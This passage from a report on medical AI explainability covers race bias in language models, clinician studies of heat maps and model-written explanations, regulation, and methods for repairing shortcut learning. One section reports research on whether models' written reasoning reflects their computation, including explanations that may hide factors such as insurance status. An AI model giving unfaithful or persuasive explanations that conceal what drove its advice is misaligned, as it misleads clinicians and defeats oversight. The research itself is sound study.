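The results were much worse when the models judged real hospital notes or written cases about pain relief. Ahsan and Wallace wrote each patient's race into otherwise identical texts and compared the log-odds that the model would answer "yes". For uterine fibroids, describing the patient as Black raised the log-odds by 0.51, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Switching off all the race-related latents they had identified reduced this difference by only 0.05, and doing so made no difference in three of the five comparisons. Telling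 the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five, though it over-corrected in the cocaine task.

The researchers suspect that in realistic notes the models spread information about race over many latents that also represent medical facts. Removing all of these latents could make the diagnosis less accurate. The asthma example had a similar problem, because other columns could still carry a pattern after someone deleted the obvious one. Sparse autoencoders are therefore more promising for finding an association to investigate than for removing it.

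### When a model needs to write

Most of the medical tests use exam questions, which a capable model may answer from memory. Results might differ on harder problems. A model computes each word in a fixed number of layers, so if a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) calls this necessity-based transparency and gives the diagnosis of a mysterious illness as an example. The model may explain an obvious abnormality on an X-ray only because it has learned to give explanations, which the hospital calls propensity-based transparency.

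Experiments outside medicine support this distinction. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two large models at many points in their reasoning. At each point they used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal numbers, and another language model to predict it from the text so far. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, well before it could be predicted from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved together for DeepSeek-R1, and the probe's lead for the other model was smaller than on the recall questions. Forcing the models to answer early gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on the probe alone.

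Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then made the model continue from the error. Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer 4% of the time on school mathematics, 22% on general exam questions and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The answer depended more on the written reasoning as the problems became harder for the model.

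Jia and Mu argue that on easy problems a model's written reasoning contains little information about how it reached its answer, and that on hard ones an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. The concern about spreading errors applies to systems that act without waiting for approval. A doctor who reads the whole text before treating anyone may still catch the wrong step. Their experiment tests only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes everything the model computed.

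The argument from necessity gives a doctor some reason to take written reasoning more seriously in a difficult case than in a routine one. But difficulty depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that on the same questions, larger models tended to settle on an answer earlier in their reasoning. A later model may therefore not need written reasoning for a case where today's model does.

Other changes could remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. Massachusetts General Hospital warns that new designs may carry intermediate results as hidden numbers instead of words, and that the need for speed may push developers to shorten the text. Training that rewards persuasiveness could also produce explanations that don't reflect the model's computation. Even a model that needs to write out how it combined ten laboratory results may leave out that the patient's insurance status affected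 its recommendation. Each explanation could look sound to the doctor reading it, and the effect of insurance status would appear only when someone compared recommendations across many patients.

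## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

A clinician at the bedside can't compare a model's recommendations across many patients as an auditor can, so she has to judge each one on its own, perhaps with a heat map or a written argument. To test whether such explanations help, researchers give clinicians cases with known diagnoses, show explanations to some of the clinicians, and count the correct diagnoses.

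Clinicians can make more correct diagnoses with an explanation for two reasons. The explanation may have led them to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, which raises their score as long as the model is usually right. Or it may have helped them notice the model's mistakes. In the invented example below, a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and each kind of explanation adds four correct diagnoses.

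| Explanation | Clinicians right where the model is right (80 patients) | Clinicians right where the model is wrong (20 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Informative | 64 | 14 | 78 |

Suppose the hospital then uses the model on new patients, for whom it is right only half the time. At the same rates, clinicians would judge 65% of these patients correctly without an explanation, 60% with the persuasive one and 75% with the informative one. Following a model's wrong advice is called over-reliance, and psychologists call the underlying tendency to trust a machine's output automation bias.

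To tell whether explanations help clinicians catch errors or just persuade them, an experiment must include wrong advice and report those cases separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made them more likely to follow it would have raised their scores.

### Heat maps from a biased model

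Sarah Jabbour and colleagues deliberately included bad AI advice in a study published in *JAMA* in 2023 and summarised in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of respiratory failure. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of which can cause respiratory failure. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map laid over the chest X-ray.

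Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and these lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients, but seeing them did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

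The result is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to expose errors at the bedside. A map that highlights the collarbones and spine instead of the lungs is about as clear a warning as a heat map can provide, but it still left an interpretability gap. A doctor had to work out that the highlighted bones pointed to bone density, that bone density was a proxy for age, and that age alone shouldn't settle the diagnosis.

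Heat maps might still be worth showing if biased predictions are rare, though a clinician at the bedside can't know how rare they are. Suppose a biased prediction lowers clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points with or without a map. A model without maps would then raise their average accuracy as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased, and a model with maps would do so as long as fewer than about 28% were.

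Even with a good model, most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction rather than the explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, review a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% once they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

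Explanations modelled on dermatologists' own criteria have done somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the model's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a significant difference. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a reader classifies correctly.) With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 did worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations also made dermatologists more confident and more trusting than predictions alone did.

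### Does step-by-step reasoning expose mistakes?

Written reasoning should be easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words.

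One group worked without AI, and each of the others saw GPT-4's advice in a different format. The short answer averaged 63 words, with either no explanation or a very brief one that mostly restated the case. The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a few words on each. The step-by-step version argued for a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

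| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis that had a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (top diagnosis) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the short answer. But as the last column shows, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the reasoning as with the short answer, so the reasoning seems to protect against errors only in comparison with the list. That result doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

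Errors in GPT-4's reasoning didn't make the radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis, either. When the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. They may have recognised these diagnoses without help. But if they were checking the reasoning to decide whether to trust GPT-4, they should have agreed less often when it contained errors.

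Part of the 12.2 points probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. One more correct case could plausibly raise a group's average by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on how well radiologists would have done on that case with wrong advice.

Attempts to remove this advantage gave mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the short answer in a statistical model that allowed for the correctness of GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where the advice could make the most difference. In a separate analysis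 that controlled for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the reasoning's advantage over the short answer was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.081).

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A radiologist who copied its step-by-step diagnoses would have scored 80%, so deferring to it more would have raised the group's accuracy. The experiment shows that step-by-step reasoning can improve diagnosis when the model is usually right, but it gives little reason to think that radiologists used the reasoning to catch the model's mistakes.

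The 80% for the list is more alarming, because doctors routinely use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so a doctor stops thinking about others. That is plausible, but the formats were wrong on different cases, the list's top diagnosis in seven of 20 and the step-by-step diagnosis in four, and the list's mistakes may have been more convincing. Radiologists can also make the same mistake as GPT-4 without being influenced by it, so a fair estimate of the harm would subtract how often radiologists without AI gave the same wrong diagnosis.

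### Expertise, and how far accuracy could fall

Lay people have less knowledge to check an explanation against, so they should be easier to mislead. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the main figures in accounts of the published version match those in the preprint.

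All participants saw a model's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a plain-language explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The language-model explanations produced the largest gain, 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone.

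| What lay people saw | Change when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The language-model explanations had the same effect as the persuasive one in the invented example. They did better than the bare prediction because the model was right 83% of the time. If the same changes held for a less accurate model, the explanations would do worse than the bare prediction once its accuracy fell below about 58%.

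The explanations rarely included features that weren't there. In one case the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so this sounded reasonable to someone who didn't know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

The physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the skin disease in a photograph, without a list of options or any information about the patient, and could enter up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 points on average.

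Language-model explanations helped the physicians least. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with them and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, according to figures from the published version reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Zewe writes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without an explanation. That is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268 in the preprint). The preprint's 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better, so adding such explanations to the prediction could lower physicians' accuracy or slightly raise it.

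Xu, Hu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and they credit the physicians' expertise. But if the physicians were right on 11.5% of the cases the model got wrong, their accuracy on those cases could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. The lay people's accuracy fell by more than that with every type of explanation.

Bad advice can also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a rash is a sign of Lyme disease. A doctor on her own would have diagnosed eczema, but she switches to pityriasis rosea, another skin condition, because the model suggests it. Both diagnoses are wrong, so her score stays the same, even though the model has changed what she believes and perhaps how she treats the patient.

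By comparison, the clinicians in Jabbour's study started at about 73% accuracy, which left plenty of room for a decline, and biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Professional training therefore doesn't make clinicians immune to biased advice, though the tasks and models in the two studies were very different.

The strongest support for the expertise explanation comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more. However, one measure of this reliance is flawed because participants who ignored the model could still count as deferential. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they were right only in cases where the model was right. Each physician saw two or three cases that the model got wrong. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of those cases between 69% and 78% of the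 time, so she would usually count as deferential if she got any other case right.

The same flaw affects another of the study's findings, that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any AI advice. Less accurate people are more likely to miss the cases the model gets wrong, whether or not they follow its advice, so the way participants were classified partly produces this result.

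Language-model explanations did help physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with these explanations and 0.084 without AI, a significant difference. A physician who can better tell when she is probably wrong knows when to ask a dermatologist, which may be more valuable in primary care than a few extra points of accuracy.

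### Before or after the doctor decides

Xu, Hu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some made a diagnosis first, then reconsidered it with the AI's help. Others saw the AI's suggestion from the start, then reviewed their answer with the suggestion hidden.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. The preprint's abstract reports worse outcomes when participants saw wrong suggestions first, but the overall comparison doesn't show a disadvantage. The main evidence for an effect is that, among physicians who saw language-model explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, treats this as the weak point in the physicians' resistance to bad advice.

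The flaw in the definition matters less here because it should affect both orders about equally. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order, so each combination had only about 19 people, and 19 points amounts to three or four of them.

Zewe's article suggests asking users for a diagnosis first, then using the AI to point out other possibilities. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a similar habit. The clinician forms her own hypotheses, treats the model's output as one more piece of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. He presents this as a framework, not as a practice that trials have shown to help patients.

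Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions significantly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards. Both findings could arise because early advice has more influence, so it does more good when it is right and more harm when it is wrong. A hospital might reasonably show advice early when the main danger is that doctors will overlook a rare disease, and later when the model often makes mistakes that doctors would avoid on their own.

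### When the explanation is wrong but the advice isn't

In most of these experiments, the explanation accompanied a diagnosis that might itself be wrong. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, also tested the effect of corrupting only the explanation. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and explains each dose using a version of Shapley values that includes interactions between features.

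Eight clinicians first chose doses for 40 cases without help, then with the model's recommendation, then with both the recommendation and its explanation. At least a week separated the rounds. The researchers measured error against doses chosen by three specialists.

| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
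| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation reduced the average error only slightly compared with showing the dose alone, and the difference was not significant. Clinicians' confidence rose at each step. Those with one to three years of practice improved significantly from the first round to the last, while more experienced clinicians hardly changed.

For ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations so that features appeared with the wrong contributions. In a shuffled explanation, low blood sugar might appear to raise the insulin dose. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible situation. The clinicians still saw the model's real dose, and nobody told them about the shuffling.

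The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, particularly for the junior clinicians. This suggests that the clinicians paid some attention to the content of the explanations and weren't just reassured by having one. It also suggests that a bad explanation can make good advice less useful. But the evidence is thin, because the study had four junior clinicians and ten cases. The researchers also measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the decline may reflect lower confidence in the dose rather than worse dosing.

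The researchers repeatedly adjusted the method behind this study's proper explanations until its output agreed with medical knowledge, but they didn't change the dosing model. In one case, a patient's insulin dose had gone down and his blood sugar had gone up. The original explanation showed this combination as a reason to give less insulin, which makes no medical sense, and the adjusted explanation showed it as a reason to give more. If the model really had made that mistake, the adjustment would have hidden it from doctors, who could have seen it in the original explanation.

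Clinicians also get evidence about a model from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), tested whether physicians learn from this evidence. An AI system labelled fictitious patients as highly sensitive or not very sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, because the treatment worked equally well in both groups. Physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the result each time, so they had enough information to discover the error.

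For example, if 12 of 20 "highly sensitive" patients recover and so do 12 of 20 "less sensitive" ones, the label doesn't predict recovery. Yet the physicians struggled to learn from results that contradicted the AI, so a hospital can't assume that its doctors will discover a faulty model through experience, even when feedback is prompt and clear. On a real ward, feedback is usually slow and unclear, and a doctor who believes the label may never treat enough "less sensitive" patients to learn that it is wrong.

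### What most studies leave out, and which designs helped

Few researchers have tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. Only 11 considered safety, and six of those tested it explicitly, for instance by including cases the model had misclassified.

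| What the studies measured | Explicit tests | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Of the other four safety tests, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the tests that found harm, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on cases the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, and more detail made their diagnoses less accurate. In the test with mixed results, explanations made clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, whether those were correct or incorrect.

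Six tests are too few to settle the question, and the wider literature is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias. But the contrast in the table is hard to dismiss. Explanations usually increase trust, and a hospital that judged them by clinicians' satisfaction would miss cases of misplaced trust. Clinicians' own sense of understanding isn't a reliable guide either, because in one of the studies it often differed from their actual understanding of the model's outputs.

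Both successful designs were meant to prevent over-reliance, whereas most explanations just accompany an answer. One used what its designers call frictional AI, which deliberately makes advice take more effort to accept so that the clinician has to think about the case. The other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments and leave the clinician to judge between them.

The judicial design's success is compatible with Spitzer and colleagues' finding that radiologists did badly with a list of diagnoses. GPT-4's list came already ranked, and the published example labels one diagnosis the "best fit" and another the "least likely", so a radiologist could accept the top entry without weighing the rest. Contrasting arguments demand more of clinicians, who can't agree with both. This would explain why they help, though two small successes don't show which part of either design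 helped.

Clinicians on a busy ward have little time for extra effort, and researchers have tested few of these designs there. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that put explanations into a working clinic as doctors made their decisions. In that study, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps and didn't change their diagnoses.

AI has helped most in trials where clinicians could check its suggestions directly. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which software marked possible growths on the screen as the doctor worked. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, up from 40.4% without the software. A doctor can look at the marked spot and judge it herself without knowing why the software marked it.

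Clinicians can't check a diagnosis from a full case history so quickly. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could read any reasons GPT-4 gave, but they didn't use its advice well enough to match its score.

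### What regulators expect clinicians to review

American and European rules both rely on clinicians to check a model's advice. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it rests on and how well it has performed. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, so it normally needs the agency's review as a device. The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to make them transparent enough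 for users to interpret the output. The people overseeing these systems must be able to understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override them. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

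The clinicians in Jabbour's study had roughly what such rules call for, since they could see what the biased model was responding to and could overrule it. The European rules also name automation bias as a danger. But knowing about the danger may not be enough, because in another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

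## Does correcting a known flaw repair the model?

Clinicians at the bedside often miss a model's errors, so it is safer for developers to remove a known flaw before releasing the model. A physician can repair an additive model by redrawing one curve, and the care-management score improved when its manufacturer changed the label it was trained to predict. A neural network that relies on a scanner marker has no curve for the marker, and its labels may already be good. Its developers have to change its behaviour indirectly, by altering the training images, the weight given to each patient, the loss function or the numbers inside the network. They also need a clinician's input, such as a judgement that the model shouldn't rely on the marker, an outline of the area to ignore or a record of which patients' images contain the marker.

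### Deciding that a feature is invalid

A scanner marker is clearly not a sign of disease, but other features are harder to judge. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs on several image collections. One collection has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network must classify as primordial or growing. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers around the follicle. But 459 of the 576 growing follicles are large and 776 of the 931 primordial ones are small, so a rule based only on size would be right about 82% of the time.

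An unrepaired network classified 84.5% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy was 72.5% when each combination of stage and size counted equally, because it did badly on small growing follicles or large primordial ones. Delzer and Bender treat size as a shortcut. That decision requires knowledge of the biology, because size does carry information about the stage. A network that ignores size may make more mistakes on typical follicles.

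A clinician can also mistake a useful feature for a flaw, such as the background brightness that helps a network correct for exposure. All the repairs below aim to make a network ignore a feature. That is right for a scanner marker, but it only partly fixes the problem with asthma in the pneumonia records, because a sound model would treat asthma as a danger.

### Changing the images

In the two-hospital example, 450 of the 500 sick patients at the first hospital have the marker, but only 50 of the 500 healthy patients do. If a clinician or technician records which images carry the marker, the developers can collect images of 400 more healthy patients with it and 400 more sick patients without it. The marker then appears on half the images in each class and no longer predicts the disease. The developers could instead discard 400 sick patients with the marker and 400 healthy patients without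 it, but that would leave only 200 of the original 1,000 patients.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* cites DeGrave and colleagues' work on COVID-19 as evidence that careful selection of images can improve performance on outside data, even when it shrinks the dataset. Pooling images from more hospitals is less reliable, because the hospital can be correlated with the disease in the pooled data, as it was for the pneumonia networks.

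If the missing patients are too rare to collect, software can generate images of them. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, one of the repairs that Delzer and Bender tested, makes small, realistic changes to each training image until the flawed network's prediction changes. A doctor then diagnoses the altered image. Suppose the software has erased the marker from a sick patient's X-ray and the prediction changes to "healthy". The doctor sees that the lungs are still diseased and labels the image "sick", and the developer adds it to the training set as another example of a sick patient without the marker. If the software has changed the disease itself, the developer discards the image.

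Nobody needs to suspect the marker in advance to use this method, but it requires diagnosing many images. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000, which would take a doctor about 11 hours at ten seconds each. They used a network trained on balanced data instead of a doctor.

Covering the marker is simpler if it always appears in the same area. A clinician outlines the area, and the developer blacks it out or paints over it with plausible background. The developer has to cover that area in every image, including images without a marker and those the hospital will take later. If only the marked images had a black rectangle, the network could use the rectangle as its new shortcut.

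Cropping out surgeons' ink stopped the false alarms on moles, but masks can't hide every cue. The follicle images already have a mask over the surrounding tissue, but the uncovered area still shows the follicle's size. A mask also wouldn't remove inverted colours, or the features that identify the hospital, which Zech and colleagues found across most of each X-ray.

### Giving rare patients more weight

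Developers can also keep all the original images and change how much each patient counts in the loss. They divide the patients into groups by diagnosis and marker, then weight each patient by the inverse of their group's size (1/450 or 1/50). Multiplying all the weights by 450 makes them easier to read without changing their effect.

| Group | Patients | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
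| Sick, marker | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Sick, no marker | 50 | 9 | 450 |
| Healthy, marker | 50 | 9 | 450 |
| Healthy, no marker | 450 | 1 | 450 |

A patient in a group of 50 now counts nine times as much as one in a group of 450. In the weighted data, the odds of sickness given the marker are 1 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so the marker adds nothing to the log-odds. The lungs still predict the disease as well as before, and a network that minimises the weighted loss should use only the lungs.

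This repair raises accuracy at the second hospital from 70% to 90%, but lowers the AUC at the first from 0.97 to 0.90. As with the edited asthma term, the repair would appear to make the model worse in an ordinary test on past patients.

The weights also make the estimates less precise, because 100 patients now account for half the total weight. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

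Mistakes in recording the marker are more serious. Suppose staff overlook it on 10% of the images that have it. The group recorded as "sick, no marker" then contains 45 patients who do have the marker and 50 who don't, and all 95 get the same weight. In the weighted data, the marker still multiplies the odds of sickness by about 2.7. This is far below the original factor of 81, but using the marker would still improve the network's predictions on that data.

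Giving rare patients more weight can also fail when a large network has memorised its training patients. Its loss on the rare patients is already almost zero, so multiplying it by nine still leaves training little to correct. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is meant to address this by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss during training. Developers combine it with a strong penalty on large network weights to discourage memorising. Group DRO requires a group label for every patient in the training and validation sets.

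### Retraining only the last layer

A network trained at the first hospital may have learned to recognise both the marker and the disease. Its last layer combines these features into a score, and the only flaw may be that this layer gives the marker too much weight. Deep feature reweighting leaves the earlier layers unchanged and retrains the last one on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. The clinician labels each image's group, and the developer can retrain the layer quickly.

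Delzer and Bender recount that, in the experiments that introduced the method, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set was enough to match Group DRO. The balanced images should be new to the network, because if it has already memorised them, it classifies them correctly from the start and the last layer hardly changes. The method also can't help if the earlier layers never learned to recognise the disease.

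### Penalising reliance on a marked region

A mask can also tell the network which pixels to ignore while leaving them in the image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the loss function for this purpose:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [ Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ) / ∂xₙⱼ ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n stands for an image, k for a possible diagnosis and j for a pixel. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the true diagnosis and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to diagnosis k. The first term rewards right answers by shrinking as the network gives the true diagnosis a higher probability.

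The middle term is the penalty for wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if a clinician has marked pixel j of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how fast the logarithms of the probabilities change as that pixel becomes brighter. The penalty therefore grows as the output becomes more sensitive to marked pixels, and λ₁ sets its strength. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large network weights θᵢ, which discourages overfitting.

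Suppose a network gives a patient with pneumonia a 90% chance of having it. The first term of the loss is then −log 0.9, or about 0.105. A clinician has outlined a scanner marker that covers 100 pixels, and brightening any one of them by one unit would raise the log-odds of pneumonia by 0.01. With two diagnoses, the derivative used in the penalty is 0.01 × (1 − 2 × 0.9), or −0.008, for each pixel. The squares of these derivatives add up to 0.0064. If the penalty's weight, λ₁, is 16, the penalty is about 0.10, so the network can reduce its loss about as much by ignoring the marker as by becoming certain of the diagnosis.

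Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on patients held back from training. That method fails here because those patients carry the same markers. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much higher one made the network's predictions no better than guessing.

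They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares. In another test, each record combined measurements of a breast tumour with four measurements of an iris flower. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test data, but accuracy hardly changed if the penalty had trained the network to ignore them.

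The clinician may not have to outline every image. In a test on simple coloured grids, Ross and colleagues switched the network to a different rule with 50 annotated images, 0.2% of the dataset, as long as every batch of training images included some of them. None of the experiments used medical images, in which disease is harder to recognise than a digit.

The penalty also shares a weakness with gradient saliency maps. If a marker has already pushed the output to its maximum, its gradient is zero and it incurs no penalty. A developer should therefore test the repaired network by erasing or swapping the marker, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays.

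Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for flaws that nobody has identified. The software trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains another that has to rely on other pixels. After several rounds, an expert chooses the network with the best reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the normal accuracy, but some later ones went back to using the squares. The expert also has to recognise good reasons from gradient maps, which people often fail to do.

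### Suppressing a concept inside the network

A cue such as a colour cast or a difference in sharpness can't be outlined on an image, but developers may be able to find it in the network's internal numbers. A clinician or technician supplies two sets of images with the same diagnosis, one with the cue and one without it. The developer measures how each internal number in a chosen layer varies with the cue, which gives a direction, v. If the diagnoses differed between the sets, v would also reflect the disease.

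One repair, called P-ClArC, moves every image to the same position along that direction:

a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

Here a is the image's list of internal numbers, vᵀa is how far the image lies along v, and z is the average list for images without the cue. Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The disease adds 5 to the first, while the marker adds 3 to the first and 4 to the second, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A sick patient has (5, 0) without the marker and (8, 4) with it. If z is (5, 0), the correction gives (5, 0) in both cases, so the marker no longer affects the later layers.

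But the correction also moves a healthy patient without the marker from (0, 0) to (1.8, 2.4). This reduces the distance between sick and healthy patients from 5 units to 4, because part of the disease signal ran in the same direction as the marker. The distance would have stayed at 5 only if the two directions were at right angles.

A related method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to v instead of changing the numbers. With either method, developers have to find the right layer largely by trial and error. RR-ClArC's penalty resembles that of Ross and colleagues, but it applies to a direction inside the network instead of the marked pixels.

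### Comparing repairs on medical images

Delzer and Bender tested these methods on nine versions of five image collections, three of them medical. Besides the follicle images, they used microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. These came from two hospitals, and one hospital's images look pinker. In the version with a strong link, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. In the version with a weaker link, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, and only the cancer images came mostly from one. Each version had 800 training images, with just eight in each rare group.

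The table gives average accuracy over the four combinations of diagnosis and cue, with accuracy for the worst combination in brackets. Methods that needed group labels were given correct labels.

| Repair | Cancer, strong link | Cancer, weaker link | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% (9.2%) | 75.4% (42.1%) | 72.5% (48.1%) |
| Last layer retrained | 63.2% (23.0%) | 81.8% (60.5%) | 82.7% (70.8%) |
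| Group DRO | 72.6% (53.9%) | 81.0% (75.6%) | 79.2% (66.7%) |
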